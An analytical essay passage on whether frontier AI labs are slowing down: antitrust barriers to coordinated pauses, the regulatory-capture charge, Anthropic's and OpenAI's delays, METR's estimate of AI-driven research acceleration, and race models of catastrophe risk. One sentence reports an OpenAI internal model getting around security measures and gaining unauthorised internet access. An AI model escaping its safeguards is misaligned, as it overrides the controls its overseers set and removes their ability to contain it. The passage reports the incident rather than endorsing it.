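US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train weaker models or release them later, customers could argue that the companies had formed a cartel. The companies might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices answered that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety.

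*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a joint slowdown and likewise considered antitrust law one of the main obstacles. Under the proposal, a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would all resume once safeguards met an agreed standard. In the loosest version, developers would take part voluntarily under public pressure, and in the strictest, the law would compel them.

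Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety and pacing. Governments would only need to permit the talks, not join them. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that a US waiver would not cover Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and the nearest equivalent it offers for agreements on standards covers only sustainability. A company that sells in both markets could therefore have a US waiver and still be sued in Europe.

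Even so, antitrust law explains only part of the companies' behaviour. It stops them from agreeing on a speed, but any of them can slow down alone. They can also lobby together for a binding legal limit and then obey it, because a law that applies to everyone is not a private agreement. Companies that cite antitrust as the reason they can't coordinate still need the argument about competition in version 3 to explain why they have done so little separately.

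OpenAI's Charter has a similar problem, which it does not address. If OpenAI agreed to stop competing with Anthropic and start helping it, the market would lose one of its largest competitors, and regulators would very likely want to examine the agreement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He means that Anthropic is trying to shape the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that the company's strategy was based on fear-mongering. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would provoke such complaints.

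Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had supported an exemption in SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects start-ups. He limits his 2026 proposals to the frontier for a similar reason. He also wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one reckless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want shared standards for every frontier lab.

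The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because it would lose the use of its best model while rivals caught up. It is also not obvious why a company seeking only advantage would ask the government to take power over its internal training. But Amodei also wants stricter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both would help leading American companies stay ahead of cheaper Chinese rivals, whether or not they improved safety. Exempting small companies does not answer the charge either, since the competitor that worries Anthropic most is unlikely to be small.

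Much would depend on details too specific for an outline, especially who licenses the evaluators and who sets the thresholds. If Congress let the leading companies write the tests, Sacks would have a good case even though Amodei's five principles are reasonable.

### What the companies did after September

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators, at least in broad terms. It offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Amodei wrote in November that work with embedded evaluators had begun. Within a day of the September essay, Altman had promised the same access at OpenAI and said more details would follow soon. His quick answer is some evidence for the race to the top. It is harder to tell how much access evaluators have had at OpenAI.

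Amodei also announced several steps on 30 November that went beyond evaluators:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company would use the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment.
- It would wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable.
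- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

These measures are concrete, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was dissatisfied in January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But the company can reverse all of the measures, since he described them as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

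The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a lab trains a better model every 90 days, and each model lets it do research one and a half times as fast as the last. Without a wait, the lab would do 135 days' worth of research at the old speed (90 × 1.5) in those 90 days. If it used the old model for the first 14 days, it would do 128 days' worth, or about 5 per cent less. A 60-day wait would cut its research by 22 per cent, and a 90-day wait by a third. If the real numbers are similar, the 14-day wait would test the procedure more than it would slow research.

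OpenAI also delayed training. In September it postponed work on its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei, by contrast, insisted that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

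OpenAI found it harder to say what general rule it wanted. Altman took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier developer to agree on a method harder still. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They asked developers to prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also called it "imperative to continue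 building smarter AI".

The education researcher Stephen Downes thought that limits which can keep rising are not limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises only after a developer has proved its safeguards would hold back a developer that couldn't. But the strength of such a limit depends on who judges the proof, and it constrains a company little if the company judges its own.

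Meanwhile, the race continued. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so its pause on general releases was probably only weeks old when Amodei announced it. By December, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models a day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement. Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei in September. On 10 November, *International Business Times UK* reported, he conceded that his forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months.

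Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mainly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's account of a filing made before the company's share sale. Much of that capacity may serve customers instead of training new models. But Anthropic still needs its revenue to keep rising to pay for it, and better models are the most obvious way to achieve that. The commitments will therefore make a long slowdown more expensive.

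### The threshold that Anthropic crossed

On 10 November, in an amended version of the same filing, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

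Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It based its declaration on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", and made it five days after METR published its own assessment of the acceleration.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop after a dramatic acceleration unless it had a specified set of stronger safeguards in place. Under version 3.4, it must carry out its own plan for ambitious security research, regular checks of Claude's alignment, and logs of all critical development work, which AI can search for signs of trouble. Outside experts must review its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. Whether Anthropic must also delay depends on its lead and its rivals' safeguards. It has not publicly claimed that no competitor will soon have such a model, or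 that all its close rivals are safe, so neither of its promises to delay appears to apply. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause less than nine months before reaching the situation where that commitment would have mattered most, even with its exceptions.

Anthropic delayed its next model that month, as defenders of version 3 would hope a company does when it thinks it should stop. But Anthropic set the length of the delay and can end it when it chooses.

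### What would count as having slowed down?

Postponing a launch may not slow the growth of capabilities if researchers keep improving the unreleased model and use it in their own work. Postponing pretraining is more promising, but engineers can use the time to find better methods and run other experiments on the chips, so Lifland's group expects a six-week pretraining delay to set progress back by only days.

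Moving staff from capability work to safety research may do more to slow a company down. About 100 people at Anthropic are now making that move. They are under 2 per cent of the 5,567 employees that LinkedIn listed in July, but a larger share of those who build models, and some of them lead that work. If they stay in safety research for a year and Anthropic doesn't replace them, the company will have given up enough capability work for its competitors to notice.

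Investors did not seem to expect Anthropic to sacrifice much, as its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. They may have welcomed the delay as a sign of careful management, and rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price. But the shares would probably have fallen if investors had thought the company was giving up its lead.

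Benchmark scores and launch dates are public, but they cover only the models that companies choose to release, often months after training. OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the loss, which scaling laws predict. An agreed measure of this kind could help regulators set limits before a model is trained and can be tested. But later training and better tools also improve models, and perplexity on ordinary text may miss those improvements.

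As of early December 2026, no public metric shows that any frontier lab has slowed down. METR's November assessment suggested the opposite, although it came too early to reflect Anthropic's new measures. If companies gave embedded evaluators their training schedules and internal test results in advance, the evaluators could report whether a company had departed from its plan and whether capabilities had grown more slowly afterwards.

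In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. Musk expects Grok 5 to overtake Claude at about that time. If it does and Anthropic still extends the delay, that will be early evidence that the company will slow down even when version 3 of its policy no longer requires it to.

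## How much safety-focused developers have sped up the field

The founders' work on scaling would matter much less if another company had been about to do the same. A developer's counterfactual speed-up is how much later a capability would have arrived without that developer. If a chatbot that appeared in November 2022 would otherwise have appeared in June 2025, the speed-up is 31 months.

A famous paper is poor evidence that a developer greatly sped up the field, because researchers cite whoever published first and rarely hear of a team that was three months behind and dropped its project. A company's size is also poor evidence, because its customers might have bought a similar product from a rival and its researchers would have worked somewhere else.

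The answer also depends on whether we imagine removing one contributor or several. Suppose two labs are each about to release the same method. Removing either lab would delay the method by a week, but removing both might delay it by two years. This matters here because the people who worried about AI safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic knew one another and often worked together. Each could truthfully say that a colleague would have done the same work, even if the group made a large difference.

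### From an early method to dangerous systems

Ellen worries about the arrival of dangerous AI, and a method that arrives early does not bring that date forward by the same amount. Suppose a developer finds a training method 12 months before anyone else would have. In the world without that developer, rivals find it a year later, but by then they have cheaper chips and other ideas ready to combine with it, so they make up much of the lost time. If this catch-up cancels 70 per cent of the gain by the time dangerous systems exist, those systems arrive 3.6 months early:

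12 × (1 − 0.7) = 3.6

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 70 per cent.

| Share of the 12-month gain that catch-up cancels | How much earlier dangerous systems arrive |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 months |
| 90% | 1.2 months |
| 70% | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 0% | 12 months |
| −50% (the gain grows) | 18 months |

The last row covers the possibility that an early success attracts money and competitors, which keeps the field moving faster. Two people could agree that the method came a year early and still give estimates of its effect on dangerous AI that differ by a factor of thirty.

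For comparison, in the model that Lifland's group used for Anthropic's training delay, a six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by two or three days, so about 94 per cent of the lost time is made up. This is largely because the lab's other research continues, and the figure may not apply to a published breakthrough that every rival can use.

### Ellen's estimate: at least a few years

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by "at least a few years". His main evidence is that Google hesitated. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT, but by his account the company avoided training on copyrighted text. Even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade executives to invest much more in language models. Google declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT came out. Ellen also repeats Hao's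 argument that Chinese companies would not have started such a project themselves. He adds that without rapid progress on GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which might then have run out of computing power.

This is good evidence that Google was slow to sell a chatbot, but weaker evidence that it could not have built one. Google published a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and had a much stronger one, LaMDA, by early 2022. Some other company would still have had to take the commercial risk. A delay of a year or two seems plausible to me, but only as a rough middle estimate. A delay of several years would require every other company to stay as hesitant as Google's executives were.

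The estimate also covers OpenAI as a whole, including Altman, Sutskever and Radford. Ellen credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles but gives no separate figure for their contribution. His estimate concerns when the chatbot arrived, whereas his argument is about when dangerous systems arrive. If OpenAI brought the chatbot forward by three years and catch-up cancels 70 per cent of that, dangerous systems arrive about 11 months early. If it cancels 95 per cent, they arrive less than two months early.

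Even a reader who defended safety-minded people at frontier labs agreed with Ellen that releasing GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines", but thought that an ordinary employee who joins a lab today has very little effect on timelines.

### Christiano's estimate: a few days

Christiano gave a far smaller estimate when he defended his work on human feedback in early 2023. He argued that safety research usually contributes little to capabilities, because few people do it, they are not trying to speed AI up, and each extra researcher adds less in a crowded field. He thought companies could get nearly the same commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable.

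In a footnote he added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top 10. He estimated that his work sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

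Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, and attributed most of that to human feedback because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. He thought the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

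Habryka and Christiano moved closer to agreement once they considered total investment in AI. Habryka estimated that this was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that this was possible and calculated that it would speed up the field by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought that more of the extra money would go directly towards AGI, and that ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

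| Who made the estimate | What they imagine removing | What arrives later | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | OpenAI | A ChatGPT-like product | At least a few years |
| Christiano | His own work from 2017 to 2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano also suspected that people who credit single events with such large effects end up explaining more than there is to explain. GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and the founding of OpenAI all influenced investment, so the credit has to be divided among them. He then pointed out that this constraint is weaker than it seems, because independent effects add in variance rather than in size. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. An event worth $10 billion accounts for 10², or 100, so there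 is room for a hundred independent events of that size.

The two also disagreed about who would have done the work instead. Christiano named John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and that the only other lab to have set up training with human feedback was Anthropic, which had largely the same people. In fact, DeepMind had also used the method, and described a chatbot trained this way, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT's release. But DeepMind researchers had helped to invent the method, so Habryka was still broadly right that the likely replacements mostly came from the same circle.

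Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and concluded that a chatbot trained that way was not a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not. One rushed product can't settle whether a viable chatbot needs human feedback, especially when outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had made it.

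Ellen's estimate and Christiano's could both be right, because they assume the absence of different things and concern the arrival of different milestones. Christiano assumes that OpenAI and its models exist when he says that GPT-4 would soon have revealed what language models could do, so his figure of one to four weeks is almost no evidence about the effect of founding OpenAI or scaling GPT. He acknowledged in the same discussion that the big argument for a harmful effect concerned safety-motivated people who trained language models, which is Ellen's main charge, but he did not estimate the size of that effect.

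The numbers reflect a disagreement about how technology develops. Christiano said he gives more weight to fundamentals, while Habryka thinks more depends on particular events. Someone who shares Christiano's view will expect catch-up to cancel most of any early gain.

### The overhang argument

Christiano gave another reason to expect a small net effect, based on the unused computing power, or compute overhang, that Altman also cited in 2023. The full argument runs as follows:

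1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful each year, whether or not AI developers use them.
2. If careful developers hold back, the gap widens between the largest model anyone has trained and the largest that someone could train.
3. Eventually a developer realises what larger models can do and spends heavily to close the gap.
4. Capabilities then rise abruptly, and most of the earlier delay disappears.
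5. Safety researchers learn most from systems that are nearly dangerous, so the delay gives them extra time when it is least useful and takes time away when it is most useful.

Christiano preferred that the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a field that already spends a lot has less room for a sudden tenfold increase. He thought that such effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding human feedback. "Most" corresponds to the 70 per cent in the example above, though he did not give a figure.

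The third step of the overhang argument assumes that somebody will catch up quickly. Governments could use the delay to restrict very large training runs, and Ellen points out that new technologies are easiest to ban while they are unprofitable and society does not yet depend on them. One reader, who was not fond of the overhang argument either, thought there was little evidence that anyone could have prevented AI advances under present economic and geopolitical conditions. That is a reasonable doubt about a permanent ban, but the argument would also fail if catch-up came late or proceeded slowly.

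The first step has a more serious weakness, because the supply of chips depends on how well AI does. After ChatGPT, Nvidia and its suppliers had good reason to invest in better designs and more production. Suppose developers have ten units of spare computing power and use six to train impressive models, which lead chipmakers to add eight. Developers now have twelve spare units instead of ten, and the models are more capable. Ellen notes that Altman himself later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in new chip factories.

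Ellen raised the growing investment in chips with the reader who defended safety-minded lab staff, but admitted not knowing how to model its effect soundly. The reader replied that earlier language models would mean a slower takeoff even with the extra chips. Neither offered numbers. The direction of the effect depends on whether early progress uses up spare chips faster than it causes companies to make new ones.

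The overhang argument also supports some kinds of acceleration better than others. Training a larger model uses spare computing power, but publishing a more efficient method, as the scaling laws paper did, makes all the remaining chips more useful. Christiano later wanted any long pause to include limits on chip production, which would reduce the overhang directly.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

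All these estimates are guesses about the past. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured one company's present pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

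They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

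Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Companies also use computing power for experiments, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which software progress depends on research labour, from people or AI, and on computing power for experiments:

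progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If computing power stays the same, AI must multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double progress. If Anthropic also doubles its computing power for experiments, doubling the labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that the company had a strong incentive to expand both together, and that allowing for this cuts the share due to AI to less than half.

Staff surveys cannot easily settle the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for not explaining what its productivity survey asked or how long people spent answering. In Tadepalli's model, a genuine fourfold increase in labour, with no extra computing power, would slightly more than double progress. But an employee who feels four times as productive may be writing more code without producing four times as much useful research.

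Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Several of its founders had published that kind of information in 2020. The secrecy makes the assessment harder to trust, but it also reduces one way Anthropic could speed up its rivals.

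METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own past. Measuring Anthropic's effect on the field would require comparing the actual world with one that has no Anthropic in it. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind were getting as much help from their own models, the whole field might have doubled its pace without Anthropic. Anthropic could also double its pace in secret without affecting anyone else's. To estimate its effect on others, researchers would need to know how much rivals learned from its methods, how much its success raised their spending, and where its staff would otherwise have worked.

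The finding does affect how much catch-up to expect in future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extrapolates the trend and finds that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, called the extrapolation naive. If it is even roughly right, rivals would have much less time to offset a gain made in 2026 than one made in 2020. A month of acceleration could therefore bring dangerous systems forward by more now than it did then.

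### How closely rivals follow

How quickly rivals match a leading model gives some indirect evidence of how replaceable the leader is. If the second-best developer is two months behind and would have progressed at the same speed without the leader, removing the leader would delay the frontier by two months.

In the early years, rivals often took close to a year to catch up with a leading model. Other labs took about nine months to release models larger than GPT-2. Huawei described a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper. A year after GPT-4 came out, Anthropic presented Claude 3 Opus as better. By November 2026, according to Amodei, American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Taken at face value, these lags suggest that removing a single leader today would delay the frontier by months rather than years.

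But the lag between a leader and its rivals can understate the speed-up, because rivals learn from the leader. Huawei's researchers had read the GPT-3 paper, so their 11 months show how long it took to copy a published result. Working it out independently would probably have taken longer. Suppose a leader reaches some capability in month 24 and its closest rival in month 26. If the rival would have needed until month 32 without the leader's methods and competitive pressure, the lag is two months but the speed-up is eight. The lag can also overstate the speed-up. If the leader's staff and investors would have joined the rival instead, the rival might have reached the capability in month 25, and the speed-up would be only one month.

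Release dates add another distortion. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, but released Claude to the public afterwards. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so when Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, one of its methods filled in the days between record-setting models.

The lag can shrink without rivals getting better at keeping up. If everyone's pace doubles, a company that was 12 months behind will be only six months behind, even though the gap in capability is the same. This may explain some of the narrowing since 2024.

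The lags therefore limit how much a leader speeds up the field by arriving first, but not how much it does so by making rivals hurry. The second effect depends on how strongly rivals react when a careful company pulls ahead, and for Anthropic in 2026 it could easily be the larger of the two.

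## What race models and experiments predict about careful developers

Economists and game theorists have modelled how competitors would respond to one another under stated assumptions, though nobody can observe how the AI race would have gone without Anthropic. Most of their models imply that an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous. Their predictions differ more on what rivals do when a company already in the race slows down.

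### How a close follower lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

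A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. With e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose its customers to the winner has a high e even if it feels no hostility, and so does a founder who trusts nobody else to use the technology well.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its expected payoffs are then:

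- about s − d if it undercuts the leader and wins
- s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win

Undercutting pays only when s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

s = d/e

or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. This matches the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The runner-up gets 0.2 whether it undercuts (0.4 − 0.2) or holds back (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up would get 0.4 by undercutting and 0.3 by holding back, so it would undercut.

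If a third team enters, the same reasoning applies to each follower separately, even if their levels of enmity differ. The leader therefore has to stay at or below the lowest d/e among its followers. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and mentioned different levels only as a possible refinement.

| Entrant | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
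| 0.1 behind the leader, enmity 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 behind the leader, enmity 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 behind the leader, enmity 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.3 ahead of the old leader, whose enmity is 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.05 ahead of the old leader, whose enmity is 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

An entrant with low enmity would accept a leader with safety of up to 0.5, so the old runner-up still sets the limit on the leader's safety. An entrant with higher enmity forces the leader to cut safety, even though the entrant never wins or takes a risk itself.

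The last two rows describe a new company that takes the lead. It can be safer than the old leader was if its lead is large, which is the hopeful case for a careful developer, but a narrow lead makes the race more dangerous. The gaps of a few months between American frontier companies look more like a narrow lead.

All the teams in this model dislike disaster equally, so a developer's good intentions matter only if they change how much it minds losing. A founder who fears what others would do with the technology would mind losing a great deal, which makes that founder dangerous even if the fear is sincere.

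### More teams, more enmity, more information

To get general results, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can overtake its rivals by taking fewer safety precautions when µ is low. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 0.4, 2 teams | µ = 0.4, 5 teams | µ = 4, 2 teams | µ = 4, 5 teams |
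|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 60% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 82% | 89% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 87% | 12% | 27% |

In any race that carries a risk of disaster, more enmity between the teams increases that risk. If two teams know each other's capabilities and µ is 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 73 to 87 per cent.

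Adding more teams usually increases the risk too. The exception is a race decided by skill in which each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak, so the risk falls from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, since states may also discover that they are far apart and have less reason to hurry.

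### When regulating the race helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers earn a little each round and the first to finish takes a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers avoid that expense and move at a higher speed, v, but with probability p they have a setback and lose everything they have earned. The simulated developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

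The analysis is simplest when the prize is large and close, because the earnings from each round then hardly matter. Count the payoff per round to each of two safe developers, who split the prize, as 1. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets v(1 − p). Both are therefore better off safe when

p > 1 − 1/v

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2v(1 − p), and leaves the safe one with nothing. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, playing safe does better only if 1 + 0 is greater than 2v(1 − p) + v(1 − p), or

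p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers as a group gain from taking risks, and regulation would only cost them money. Above 78 per cent, safe behaviour spreads without help. Between the two, developers would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues support regulation in this middle range.

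The range of risk in which regulation helps depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners. If the gain is only 10 per cent, regulation helps at any risk from 9 to 70 per cent. More developers also widen the range, because a single unsafe one is enough to win the race. With enough developers, safe behaviour no longer spreads by itself at any level of risk.

When the prize is far away, steady earnings matter more than finishing first, and safe behaviour spreads more easily. Han and colleagues conclude that if the risk is also low, developers may be too careful, and that governments should encourage them to take more risks. Most frontier lab leaders' forecasts imply that the prize is close, so this conclusion would apply to the AI race only if those forecasts are badly wrong.

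The case against regulation at low risk also depends on counting only the developers' losses. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their main results for a close prize held when developers shared one another's setbacks, but bystanders have no payoff in the model. It therefore makes no distinction between a 20 per cent chance of losing a product and a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe for the public. If the public's losses count too, regulation becomes worthwhile at a lower risk than 33 per cent.

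### Do rivals slow down when one company does?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it expected less careful developers to carry on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve in a hypothetical race between three equal labs. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. All three share the risk of a catastrophe, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

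In the main scenario, the labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, get through the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they could agree on a common rule that maximised their joint profits, ignoring harm to anyone else, they would spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability research, take 69 months to get through the takeoff and face a 6 per cent risk.

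| Who slows down to 0.06 per cent | Research by the other labs | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One lab | 35% | 57% |
| All three labs | None remain | 6% |

One lab's restraint has some effect on its rivals, but it achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule would, and the careful lab gives up almost all its chance of winning the prize.

A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 per cent, while a group bound by a common rule would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 per cent. The chance to take the prize from rivals accounts for 7.5 of the racing lab's 8.3 per cent. The rest comes from impatience for profits and from each lab counting only its own third of the danger it creates.

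Rivals don't always slow down in response. When one lab falls back slightly, each of the others becomes likelier to win. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but going faster may also improve its chances by more than before. Gan shows that which effect is larger depends on the number of labs, N, and on how much the prize is worth compared with what each lab keeps even if it loses. Rivals slow down if that ratio is above

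N(N − 2)

and speed up if it is below. With two labs they always slow down. With three the prize has to be worth more than three times what a loser keeps, and with four more than eight times. A careful company's example therefore has less pull in a crowded field, unless the prize is enormous.

Adding labs also makes the race riskier. In the main scenario, two labs would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and run a 53 per cent risk. The risk rises to 75 per cent with three labs and 81 per cent with four. This is relevant to the founding of Anthropic, although the calculation assumes that the extra lab is no more careful than the others.

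These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and simply assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, so there is less to gain from an agreement.

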